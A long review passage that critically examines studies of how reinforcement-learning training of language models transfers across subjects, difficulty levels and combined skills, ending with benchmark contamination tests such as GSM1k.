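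The gains across categories are mostly larger than the gains within them, but these gains aren't comparable because the two experiments used different test questions. The untrained model scored 89.7 percent on arithmetic in the first experiment and 29.6 percent in the second.

The format reward may also explain part of the gains. Training gave a reward of 1.0 for a right answer and a separate 0.2 for putting the answer in the required format. The tables count only right answers, but format still affects the scores because the checking program has to find an answer before it can mark it right. The starting score of 0.8 percent in geometry could mean that the model couldn't do the problems or that it put its answers in the wrong place. Stojanovski and colleagues acknowledge that the steep early rise in reward came partly from learning the format. Training a copy of the model on the format reward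 alone could separate the two effects.

Tests from outside the library are less open to this problem because they have their own prompts and scoring. Stojanovski and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, then ran them on two such tests. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, both models gained 0.5 points, less than half the standard error. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama rose from 45.1 to 46.2 percent, which is close to noise. Qwen rose from 48.5 to 58.2 percent, which is far too large a gain to be chance, although there is evidence that Qwen models had already seen MATH questions in pre-training.

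### Eighteen released models

Hu and colleagues took 18 models that other developers had already trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its own starting model on 16 benchmarks. Four benchmarks cover mathematics, seven cover code, and five cover knowledge-intensive subjects (one each for law, finance and checking statements against tables, and two for medicine). The average changes hide enormous variation between models:

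| Model | Trained on | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero Reasoner 7B | Code | +30.12 | −23.31 | 53.43 |
| Skywork-o1 8B | Mathematics, code | +6.96 | −26.41 | 33.37 |
| DeepScaleR 1.5B | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 | 3.73 |
| Absolute Zero Reasoner 14B | Code | +25.01 | +24.34 | 0.67 |
| OREAL 7B | Mathematics | −0.41 | +8.44 | −8.85 |
| Thespis 8B | Chat | −26.01 | −4.73 | −21.28 |
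| Mean of all 18 | | +2.87 | −3.19 | 6.07 |

The paper lists Thespis's difference as −2.13, which is a misprint, since −26.01 minus −4.73 is −21.28. For 5 of the 18 models, the change was better out of domain than in domain. The median difference is about 2.5 points, compared with a mean of 6.07, because a few models with large differences raise the mean.

The mean in-domain change is just as sensitive to which models are included. It is +2.87 across all 18 models, but −0.2 without the 7B and 14B versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner. Reinforcement learning lowered the in-domain score of 8 of the 18 models.

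Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the starting point for the 7B version, scored 0.5 percent on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 67.3 percent. The 7B model can surely write short programs too, so it was most likely giving answers that the scoring program couldn't use. After reinforcement learning it scored 76.8 percent. Some of that gain may come from better programming, but much of it probably comes from learning to answer in a usable form.

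Hu and colleagues use Absolute Zero Reasoner 7B as their main example of narrow learning because it trained on almost no outside data and improved a lot in its own subject while losing 23.31 points elsewhere. Its scores on individual benchmarks don't support this. It improved on six of the nine out-of-domain benchmarks, including GSM8K (from 11.4 to 80.1 percent) and TabFact, a table-checking test (from 22.8 to 76.1 percent). Its largest fall was on LegalBench, from 61.7 to 17.5 percent. LegalBench, a large benchmark, would need at least 43 percent of the weight for the average change to be −23.31. If all nine benchmarks count equally, the model gained 14.1 points out-of-domain. Another table in the paper lists the same model's out-of-domain change as −38.80, with no explanation of the discrepancy.

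Scores can also fall because the scoring program cannot read a model's answers. Skywork-o1's score on TabFact fell from 64.2 to 7.1 percent. Each TabFact question asks whether a statement is true or false, so guessing would get about half right. Training may have damaged the model's reasoning about tables, but a score this far below half mostly shows that the program could no longer read its answers.

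The in-domain label is also doubtful for some models. Thespis was trained on chat and Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano on instruction following, but none of the 16 benchmarks tests either skill. Judging by the size of the reported changes, the study appears to have counted law, medicine and finance as in-domain for both models. Both are among the five models that did better out-of-domain.

Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on code. Models trained only on code gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics, but this group includes the two Absolute Zero models with the odd starting scores. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.27 points on the knowledge benchmarks. Hu and colleagues conclude that learning carries over between mathematics and code, but not from them to law, medicine or finance.

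### Training on one subject at a time

Released models differ in training data, algorithm and settings, so Hu and colleagues also trained three models of their own that differed only in subject. All three began as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that had already learned to reason at length from the writing of DeepSeek R1. Each trained with GRPO on 40,000 problems from mathematics, code or knowledge-intensive subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent on some of the benchmarks:

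| Benchmark | Before | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code | Trained on knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| BigCodeBench (code) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
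| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |

The model trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in-domain and lost 1.81 out-of-domain. It improved on six of the seven code benchmarks, so the loss came from the knowledge benchmarks, mostly FinBench. The model trained on code improved unevenly even in-domain. It did worse on HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, but more than doubled its score on BigCodeBench.

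The model trained on knowledge questions improved on all four mathematics benchmarks but scored lower in its own subject. It had learned something from its training questions, since its average reward on them rose by 71 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning includes structured reasoning, and that knowledge subjects are too varied to help one another. Some of the result may have a simpler explanation. All three models scored lower on FinBench and MedQA, whatever they trained on, so the training may have a general effect on a model's answers that lowers these scores. The knowledge training questions also came from a mix of subjects, and the model was rewarded for matching a reference answer exactly, so the training shared a label with the law and finance tests but not necessarily a kind of task.

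To support their account, Hu and colleagues measured how similar the subjects are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 1,470 test questions, and GPT-4o tagged each step of its reasoning as one of eight types, such as planning, calculating or checking. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of step type $i$ in two subjects, the Jeffreys divergence between them is

$$J = \sum_i (p_i - q_i)\,\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The measure is 0 when the shares are identical and grows as they differ. It was 0.18 between mathematics and code, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge, and 0.69 between code and knowledge. This order fits the finding that mathematics and code help each other. But the measure is symmetric (swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves it unchanged), so it can't explain why training on knowledge helped with mathematics while training on mathematics didn't help with knowledge.

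When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model gained 6.47 points in-domain and 1.41 out-of-domain, both statistically significant. The out-of-domain gain came largely from MedQA, where accuracy rose from 20.1 to 53.5 percent. Accuracy on MBPP fell from 56.1 to 39.5 percent, so the average is a poor summary of the out-of-domain results. Hu and colleagues note that the difference between the two gains, 5.06 points, is close to the 4.94 of the first model, and conclude that weak generalisation is inherent to this kind of training. The differences are similar, but the Llama model improved outside mathematics, while the Qwen model got worse.

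Hu and colleagues also tracked accuracy during a training run on mathematics. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points in-domain and lost 0.31 out-of-domain. After 1,200 steps, it had gained 4.72 points in-domain and lost 1.47 out-of-domain.

These effects are small compared with the variation between runs. The first mathematics model scored 87.1 percent on MATH500, a 500-question sample of MATH. The model from the longer run scored 72.6 percent after one pass over the data, although its training up to that point should have been the same. The study's significance test accounts for variation from the choice of questions, but not from training the model again.

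### Easy and hard benchmarks

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used more subjects and larger models. They started from the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, which have only been pre-trained. They trained separately on six subjects, with 3,000 examples each: mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation (working out what a program will output without running it). Another run combined all 18,000 examples. They tested every model on 13 benchmarks.

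Training on other subjects clearly helped on the easier mathematics and code tests, such as MATH500 and HumanEval, but helped much less on the harder ones, AIME 2024 and the contest problems of LiveCodeBench. It made almost no difference on the tests with the lowest starting scores, including ARC-AGI. Scores on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly when the model trained on those subjects directly. The 32B model showed the same pattern, with somewhat more transfer to tables.

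Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had already taught the models a lot of mathematics, code and science, which reinforcement learning on any subject can draw out, but that skills rare in web text have to be practiced directly. This is plausible and fits their comparison with other developers' models. Their final 7B model, Guru, was trained on all six subjects, including zebra puzzles, and scored 39.4 percent on new zebra puzzles. Two 7B models that other groups had trained on mathematics scored 1.0 and 0.6 percent. But Cheng and colleagues didn't measure how much of each subject was in the pre-training text, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

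The main chart makes the size of the transfer hard to judge because it colours each result by its position between the lowest and highest accuracy on that benchmark. Accuracies of 3, 4 and 5 percent would therefore get the same colours as 30, 50 and 70 percent. A warm colour means that a model did well compared with the others on that test, but the gain may be tiny.

Cheng and colleagues also tested each model every ten steps and kept the version with the best average over the 13 benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks are outside the subject a given model was trained on, so this choice favours versions that happen to generalise well. Hu and colleagues did not select their three models this way, which may be one reason they found less transfer.

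Another experiment compared two sets of mathematics problems, one of mixed difficulty and one mostly hard. After 200 steps of training on each, the 7B model had these scores in percent:

| Benchmark | Mixed problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
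| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

Training on harder problems raised every mathematics score but lowered the HumanEval score by 9.2 points. That is 15 of its 164 tasks, about two standard errors, so the loss is probably real. HumanEval accuracy had collapsed partway through training on the hard set. This complicates comparisons between studies, because "trained on mathematics" can describe both columns of the table, and anyone who used only the hard problems would report much less transfer to easy code.

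Cheng and colleagues' run on a mixture of subjects did as well as or better than their single-subject runs on most tests. Hu and colleagues also trained on a mixture, but their model lost 3.62 points in mathematics. One important difference is that Cheng and colleagues' mixture contained all 3,000 examples from each subject, so the model trained on as many mathematics examples as the mathematics-only model, plus 15,000 from other subjects. Hu and colleagues kept the total at about 40,000, so their model trained on only a third as many mathematics problems as in a mathematics-only run. Neither mixed run is an out-of-domain test, because every subject on the test was also in the training data.

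Guru was also tested on two suites outside its six training subjects. IFEval checks whether a model obeys precise instructions about its output, and the parts of LiveBench used here cover language, reasoning and data analysis. General-Reasoner, a 7B model trained mostly on science and mathematics, beat Guru-7B by 39.6 to 35.8 percent on IFEval and 19.8 to 18.6 percent on LiveBench. The 32B version of Guru beat its two rivals on both tests, though it led the closer one by only 0.2 points on IFEval. Most of Guru's large overall lead comes from subjects it was trained on.

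### BIG-Bench Hard after training on mathematics

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, propose a reward that favours longer attempts on problems the model fails and shorter ones on problems it solves. They trained only on mathematics and used BIG-Bench Hard to check whether this had damaged other abilities. The whole suite is out-of-domain here. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after training with standard GRPO:

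| | Qwen2.5-3B before | Qwen2.5-3B after | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 40.6 | 47.4 | 80.2 | 81.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 7.1 | 4.8 | 22.2 | 29.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 43.9 | 49.1 | 71.4 | 75.8 |
| HumanEval | 61.5 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 55.3 | 55.9 | 79.3 | 80.8 |

Lin, Yang and colleagues conclude that reasoning patterns from mathematics transfer effectively to broader tasks. The gains on BIG-Bench Hard are 0.6 and 1.5 points, and a score near 55 percent on 6,511 questions has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The new reward did no better than standard GRPO, with scores of 55.8 and 80.6 percent. The results show little transfer, but they do show that the training caused no general damage, which the check was meant to test.

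Scores on individual subtasks further weaken the case for transfer. For Qwen2.5-3B, 57 percent of the total gain comes from spotting errors in translations, where accuracy rose from 30.8 to 40.0 percent, and this language task has no obvious link to mathematics. Accuracy barely changed on the algorithmic tasks, where practice in mathematics should help most. It rose by 1.6 points on multistep arithmetic and 0.4 on object counting, and changed by −0.8 to +1.2 points on the three versions of tracking shuffled objects.

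For Qwen3-4B, the published subtask scores average 75.9 percent before training and 77.1 after, a gain of 1.2 points rather than the 1.5 given by the published averages. Some of the starting scores are also impossible. Each question in a 250-question subtask is worth 0.4 points, so no number of right answers gives the 58.5 percent listed for disambiguation QA. The starting scores may be rounded or come from a different set of questions, and either would make a gain of about one point hard to trust. The largest change on any subtask was a drop from 37.8 to 27.6 percent on logical deduction with seven objects.

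Results are similar on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the harder successor to BIG-Bench Hard. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained the base version of Qwen3-8B on mathematics, science and ordinary chat. Their model scored 46.0 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 29.1 percent for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version of Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard the two scored 16.3 and 15.3 percent. Their model led by 17 points in competition mathematics but by only 1 point on the broader suite. These leads don't measure gains from the training, which started from the base model rather than the instruction-trained one.

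### Why the studies seem to clash

The studies define "domain" very differently. Every category in Reasoning Gym consists of generated puzzles with answers that a program can check. Nearly all of these categories would count as structured reasoning under the scheme of Hu and colleagues, who also found transfer between structured subjects. The losses they report come mainly from law, medicine and finance, which Reasoning Gym doesn't test. Training on algorithms can therefore help with algebra even though training on mathematics doesn't help with finance.

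The starting model probably explains even more. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), the base version of Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics and gained 24.4 points on HumanEval, a coding test, rising from 58.5 to 82.9 percent. Lin, Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics, but they started from the instruction-trained version, which gained 3.2 points on HumanEval. The base model gained about three times as much on code as on MATH500, where it rose from 71.6 to 79.8 percent, and its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, stayed at 43.4 percent. Practice in mathematics is unlikely to teach more programming than mathematics, so much of the gain on code probably came from learning to give a usable answer, as with LLaMA2-7B in the distillation experiments.

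To address this problem, Cheng and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy levelled off, so that it had finished learning to follow instructions. They also repeated the experiments with the 32B model, which followed instructions better from the start. These checks make the final scores comparable with one another, but a gain over the untrained base model still includes what the model learned about how to answer.

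This affects BIG-Bench Hard less, because Lin, Yang and colleagues put three solved examples in each prompt, which show even an untrained model the answer format. That may be part of why the gains on the suite were so small.

The size and weighting of the tests also affect the results. Hu and colleagues ran the 30 problems of AIME 2024 sixteen times for each model and counted every run as a question, so AIME's 480 questions have almost as much weight as the 500 in MATH500. LegalBench dominates many of their out-of-domain averages because it has so many questions. Reasoning Gym's 50-question tests give every category the same weight but are too short to detect small changes.

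Finally, the size of a gain depends on which model the researchers use for comparison. Zeng and colleagues trained one model only on questions with checkable answers and another on a mixture that included chat. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, the first scored 71.5 and the second 84.8, and they conclude that training on checkable questions alone doesn't transfer well to general use. In *Where and What to Reward?*, training on mathematics alone raised the base version of Qwen3-4B from 26.5 to 64.2 on the same test, which looks like strong transfer. That gain is measured against a model that had barely learned to answer at all, whereas Zeng and colleagues compared their model with one that had practised chat. They don't report the Arena-Hard score of their base model, but if it was anywhere near 26.5, their model trained only on checkable questions also gained a great deal.

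## Experiments that set the distance between training and test questions

Studies that sort existing benchmarks into subjects can't measure how far apart two subjects are. Some researchers avoid this problem by writing the programs that generate both the training and the test questions. For example, a program that generates highest-common-factor questions can use numbers of up to 12 digits for training and 15 to 20 digits for testing, and keep everything else the same, so that any drop in accuracy is due to the longer numbers.

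Only this design can isolate which change breaks a model's performance. But the questions are artificial and the training is narrow, so the results don't show how a model trained on much of the web and on many kinds of task would do. The researchers also know the exact distance only from the questions they generated. If they start from a pre-trained model, its earlier training data may have included similar questions.

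### Four letters and two operations

*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, by Zhao, Tan and colleagues at Arizona State University, removes that last uncertainty by training models from scratch. Each question gives a four-letter string and two operations to apply in order. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL with F1 and then F2, the model should write the intermediate string NCCY and then the answer CCYN.

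There are 26⁴ = 456,976 strings of four letters. The default model has about 68,000 parameters, compared with about 8 billion in Llama 3 8B. It is trained only on these questions.

Zhao and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. These are some of the results, counting an output as right only if both the working and the answer match exactly:

| Change | Training | Test | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
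| None | F1 then F1 | F1 then F1 | 100 |
| New combination | The other three pairs | F1 then F1 | 0.01 |
| F1 in a new position | F1 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 0 |
| New operation | F2 then F2 | F1 then F1 | 0 |
| Shorter string | 4 letters | 3 letters | 0 |
| Longer string | 4 letters | 5 letters | 0 |

The mistakes closely match what the models practised in training. A model that had practised only F1 followed by F2 was asked to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It wrote the correct intermediate string, UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU instead of HUSP. Another model, trained on four letters, answered a five-letter question with four letters. Similarly, a model trained to apply F1 twice was asked to apply it once to AABD and answered AABD, which is the result of applying F1 twice.

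The score of 0.01 percent on the new combination is about what a model would get if it always applied F2 after F1. The correct answer is the original string, because applying F1 twice moves each letter 26 places. Applying F1 and then F2 gives that answer only for strings like ANAN, which are 26 of the 456,976 possible strings, or 0.006 percent.

The training data also did little to favor a better rule. In the three training pairs, F2 always came after F1, so the habit "after F1, do F2" fits the data just as well as the rule "do whatever the second label says". The model didn't learn the general rule from three pairs of two operations, but a richer set of operations might have taught it.

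Scoring only the answer can hide faulty working. F1 and F2 give the same result in either order, so a model trained on F1 then F2 scored 100 percent on the answers to F2 then F1, although its working was wrong every time. Zhao and colleagues then added F3, which reverses the string. The order of F2 and F3 affects the result, and the model got no answers right when they swapped the two.

The format tests randomly inserted, deleted or replaced parts of the question. Insertions hurt performance most and deletions least. Changes to the letters and operation names lowered performance, while changes to the rest of the prompt had little effect. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since no solver can work out the answer if a meaningless mark has replaced one of the letters.

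The model failed on new combinations, but generally began to handle them after fine-tuning on 0.015 percent of the unseen kind of question, or about 70 examples if that is a share of the full set. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch because it adds the new questions to the training distribution without teaching a general method.

They also offer a theorem that accuracy falls exponentially as a question becomes more novel. The proof assumes that the chance of success is

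$$\pi = \pi_0\,\rho_a^{\,n_a}\,\rho_f^{\,n_f}\,\rho_c^{\,n_c}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the chance of success on familiar questions, $n_a$ and $n_f$ count the new letters and new operations, $n_c$ is 1 if the combination is new and 0 otherwise, and each $\rho$ is a number between 0 and 1. Every new feature therefore multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor, so the exponential fall is built into the assumption. The scores can't test it, because accuracy was already close to zero at the smallest change.

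### The objection from model size

In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke doubts that these results carry over to models with 1, 10 or 100 billion parameters. He puts the tested model at about 600,000 parameters, which is more than the default has, and argues that a model this small may be able to apply operations in sequence without being able to break them into reusable parts. He adds that developers succeeded in building reasoning models only once the underlying models were capable enough.

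Goedecke also objects to the task. Models such as DeepSeek R1 try an approach and switch to another when it isn't working. The letter puzzles have only one fixed procedure, so he calls them computation rather than reasoning.

The current version of the paper answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and found that the larger ones did better near the training data but failed in the same way further from it. They also fine-tuned two pre-trained models on the puzzles:

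| Test | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen3 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as training | 100 | 100 |
| New combination of operations | 8.52 | 0.01 |
| One step instead of two | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps instead of two | 0 | 0.26 |
| 5 percent noise in the question | 32.30 | 9.96 |
| 30 percent noise in the question | 1.09 | 0.22 |

The models' scores on noisy questions are lower than missing information can explain. If noise affects each letter and each operation name with a probability of 5 percent, about 74 percent of questions keep all six of these items intact (0.95⁶), but the models scored 32 and 10 percent.

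This is good evidence that size alone, at least up to 14 billion parameters, doesn't prevent the collapse, but weaker evidence about how such models reason in ordinary use. The fine-tuning used 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3 million examples from one narrow family of puzzles. Supervised training on unvarying prompts produced the same rigidity in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban model. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the two models did before fine-tuning, when the operations could have been explained to them in plain English. The collapse may therefore come from the training method as much as from any limit on what the models can do. Goedecke's point about the task also still applies, since the larger models solved the same fixed puzzles.

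### OMEGA: harder, combined and new problems

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used real mathematics, a larger model and reinforcement learning. They wrote 40 programs that each generate one type of problem, in areas including algebra, geometry, number theory and logic puzzles. The problems are comparable in difficulty to those in the AIME competition. Each program has a difficulty setting, such as the number of digits or the size of a grid.

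They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time, all from the two easiest levels, and tested it at three kinds of distance. These are sample pairs:

| Distance | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | The same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
| Combined | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the roots of a cubic | Find the highest common factor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$ |
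| New approach | Find the rank of a 4 × 4 matrix of given numbers | Find the rank of an n × n matrix with 1 where row plus column is even and 0 elsewhere |

The combined problem requires factoring as well as the idea of a common factor. The polynomials are $(x^2+1)(x^3-1)$ and $(x^2+1)(x^2-4)$, so the answer is $x^2+1$. The last problem asks for a matrix's rank, the size of the largest set of rows in which none is a combination of the others. Elimination, the usual method, takes many steps for a large matrix, but this one has only two row patterns, so its rank is 2 at any size.

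#### Harder problems of the same type

Training helped most on harder versions of familiar problems, though the gains varied a lot. On zebra puzzles, the model started at 30 percent and gained 61 points on new puzzles at the training levels and 53 points one level up. In geometry, it started below 15 percent and gained 31 and 8 points on the same two tests. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version specialised in mathematics, gained an average of 51 points in-domain and 24 on harder problems.

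On highest common factors, accuracy one level up rose only from 6 to 10 percent. At the hardest level it stayed at 3 percent, even after training on the four levels below. The levels aren't comparable between problem types. One level in zebra puzzles adds a person or an attribute to the grid, while one level in common factors can add five or more digits. The distance is therefore known exactly within one type of problem, but it can't be used to show that the model generalises further in logic than in arithmetic.

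Sun and colleagues also ran four leading models of early 2025, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini, without training them. All four scored near 100 percent on the easiest levels, and their scores fell towards zero as the problems got harder. In one of the hardest problem types, the model must count the ways a set of letters can fill several boxes. A short program solves a typical example by tracking 36 states. Sun and colleagues estimate that writing this out would take about 21,000 tokens (word pieces), well within the models' limits, but no model solved this type at the hardest level, even with 32 attempts per problem.

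Arithmetic mistakes don't seem to explain the fall. In R1's wrong answers to matrix problems, the share of the reasoning spent on calculation dropped from about 65 percent at the easiest level to below 40 percent at a harder one, and guesses about the answer took its place. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the harder levels.

#### Combined skills and new approaches

For the combined problems, the model was trained on two skills separately and then tested on a problem that needed both. One pair of skills was counting the regions in overlaid, rotated polygons and counting patterns in random words. Training raised accuracy on the polygons by nearly 70 points from 13 percent, and on the patterns from 6 to 22 percent. On the test problem, counting the rectangles in a 12-sided polygon, accuracy rose from 5 to 20 percent. This was the largest gain for any combination, and most combinations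 showed little or no gain.

Sun and colleagues conclude that models that master both skills still fail to combine them. The polygon example doesn't support this well, since a model that solves 22 percent of the pattern problems hasn't mastered them. The combined tests also had only 20 to 50 questions, so a gain of 15 percentage points could mean as few as three more correct answers.

A follow-up experiment suggests that the gain depended on the skills involved. Replacing the pattern problems with a different counting task cut the gain from 15 points to 5. Replacing the polygon task instead cut it to 2, and replacing both turned it into a loss of 3 points.

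The model did worst on problems that needed a new approach, usually scoring near zero on them after training, even where it had improved greatly on the training type. On matrix rank, it gained 56 points on ordinary matrices but lost 30 points on specially structured ones, where it had started at 70 percent. A drop of that size is about two standard errors on 20 questions and three on 50, so it is probably real. Training seems to have made the model more likely to use elimination and less likely to look for a pattern. In one geometry setting, accuracy on the new type rose by 10 points, but the model's working showed that it was still using the old method, which happened to work on the simplest examples.

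### Whether the pattern held

Later studies with reinforcement learning have replicated the results on harder problems and on new approaches, but their results on combining skills are much more positive.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, applied OMEGA's three distances to programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 6,000 easy problems, each asking for a program that simulates a bouncing ball with one complication, such as a rotating box or gravity. The trained model scored 70 to 85 percent at the training level, 50 to 75 percent one level up, 15 to 50 percent two levels up and in single digits at the hardest level. Its scores stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as a starting position that makes the ball's path repeat exactly.

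Accuracy on combined problems rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent, in sharp contrast with OMEGA. The researchers suggest that a program can handle two complications by joining two pieces of code, while the combined mathematics problems require a new line of reasoning. Combined problems can therefore be much further from the training problems in one experiment than in another, even when the experimenters control the questions.

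The training method matters too. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues used text operations much like those in the letter puzzles. A model that learned to combine operations through reinforcement learning could also combine skills in a different task, provided it had already learned that task's individual skills. Ordinary next-word training on the same data had no such effect. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) uses 24 of the same operations and adds 10 ways of arranging them. Reinforcement learning after supervised training also substantially improved accuracy there, on nested operations at several depths. These results suggest that the collapse on the letter puzzles came partly from supervised training on very few operations.

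*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, another 2026 study, pre-trained a model only on chains of simple symbol replacements, then rewarded it for correct final answers. The resulting model solved new problems that the pre-trained model rarely solved even when given far more attempts. Contamination can't explain this because, as with the letter puzzles, the researchers knew everything the model had seen in training.

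Larger models can also carry combination further than they practised it. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins two mathematics problems so that the answer to one becomes an input to the other. The test joined three problems. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight attempts:

| Model size | Trained on single problems | Trained on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.27 | 69.39 |
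| 8 billion | 46.42 | 73.73 |
| 14 billion | 70.09 | 80.35 |
| 30 billion | 58.49 | 78.38 |

Every model improved by at least about 10 points after training on pairs. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format of the joined problems, which the models trained on single problems had not seen in training. The result still differs sharply from the letter puzzles, where neither fine-tuned model could go from two steps to three. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills was not always enough for the combined tasks.

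Length and combination are easy to confuse because a combined problem is usually longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated them with Countdown, a game in which the player must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Solutions that use the same numbers can have different structures. For example, (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced, while a − (b − (c − d)) nests to the right. After reinforcement learning, models could solve problems with more numbers and with structures they had not seen in training. They learned balanced structures first and remained weak on those that nest to the right, even when the depth was the same.

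Findings still conflict on whether reinforcement learning can teach a model a method it didn't already have. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic problems with made-up symbols for the numbers 0 to 10. The model first learned from worked solutions with two to five steps, then practised with reinforcement learning on problems with six to nine. Some problems ask for a result, which suits working forwards, and others ask for the unknown starting number, which suits working backwards. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50 to 60 percent on the longer problems, while models that had seen both reached at least 95 percent by learning which one to use. The models didn't develop any new method during reinforcement learning.

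*RL Grokking Recipe* provides a counterexample. The researchers wrote puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the model can't have seen solutions before. On one type of puzzle, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved no problems in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding it only for complete solutions taught it nothing, since there were none to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. After about 450 more steps with almost no success, accuracy suddenly rose and eventually reached 100 percent. Practice on related puzzles could replace the partial credit, but only if they had a similar structure. Puzzles about matching patterns of colours prepared the model for this type, while equally hard ones about reading colours as numbers did not. On a harder type of puzzle, the model still solved nothing, even with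 partial credit.

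## New and altered questions for models with undisclosed training data

The companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data, so nobody outside them can say which tests are in-domain. Outsiders can't hold out part of the data for testing or retrain the model without it, but they can write a new version of a public test and compare the model's scores on the two. If a model stored the answers to the public questions during training, it should do worse on the new ones.

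The drop is a model's score on the public test minus its score on the new version. It differs from the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy because new school arithmetic problems, for example, are still in a domain that any large model has probably trained on heavily. A model with no drop can solve new questions of the same kind, but it may still fail on other kinds.

### A newly written copy of GSM8K

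By 2024 the best models scored above 95 percent on GSM8K, the set of school word problems from OpenAI. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k. One asks at what price someone who bought 6 shares at $40 each must sell them to make $24. (The answer is $44.)

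Most of the effort went into making the two sets equally hard. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems with a given number of steps and wrote a new one of the same length, without help from a language model. Someone else then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the team threw out any on which the two answers differed. The surviving problems had slightly larger answers than GSM8K's, so the team discarded some until the sizes matched. It then checked the result in three ways:

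- People who saw four GSM8K problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing.
- People working against the clock solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes.
- Two models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets. This is the weakest check, because such old models solve few of these problems at all.

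The models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. With more than 1,200 questions in each set, the standard error of a drop is between 1 and 2 points, so chance can't explain a drop of 8. Nearly every model in Microsoft's Phi family and Mistral's family did worse on the new problems, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models barely changed. Even the models with large drops could reason to some extent. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower but still solved more than half of the new problems.

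Contamination explains only part of the drop in accuracy. A model tends to assign a higher probability to text it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues found a modest rank correlation (0.36) between the probability a model assigned to the GSM8K test questions and the size of its drop. But Math-Shepherd, which had a large drop, assigned the questions a fairly low probability, and the Llemma models, whose published training data contains a few GSM8K questions, had almost no drop. Developers can also tune a model to a benchmark without training on it, for instance by releasing whichever version scores best.

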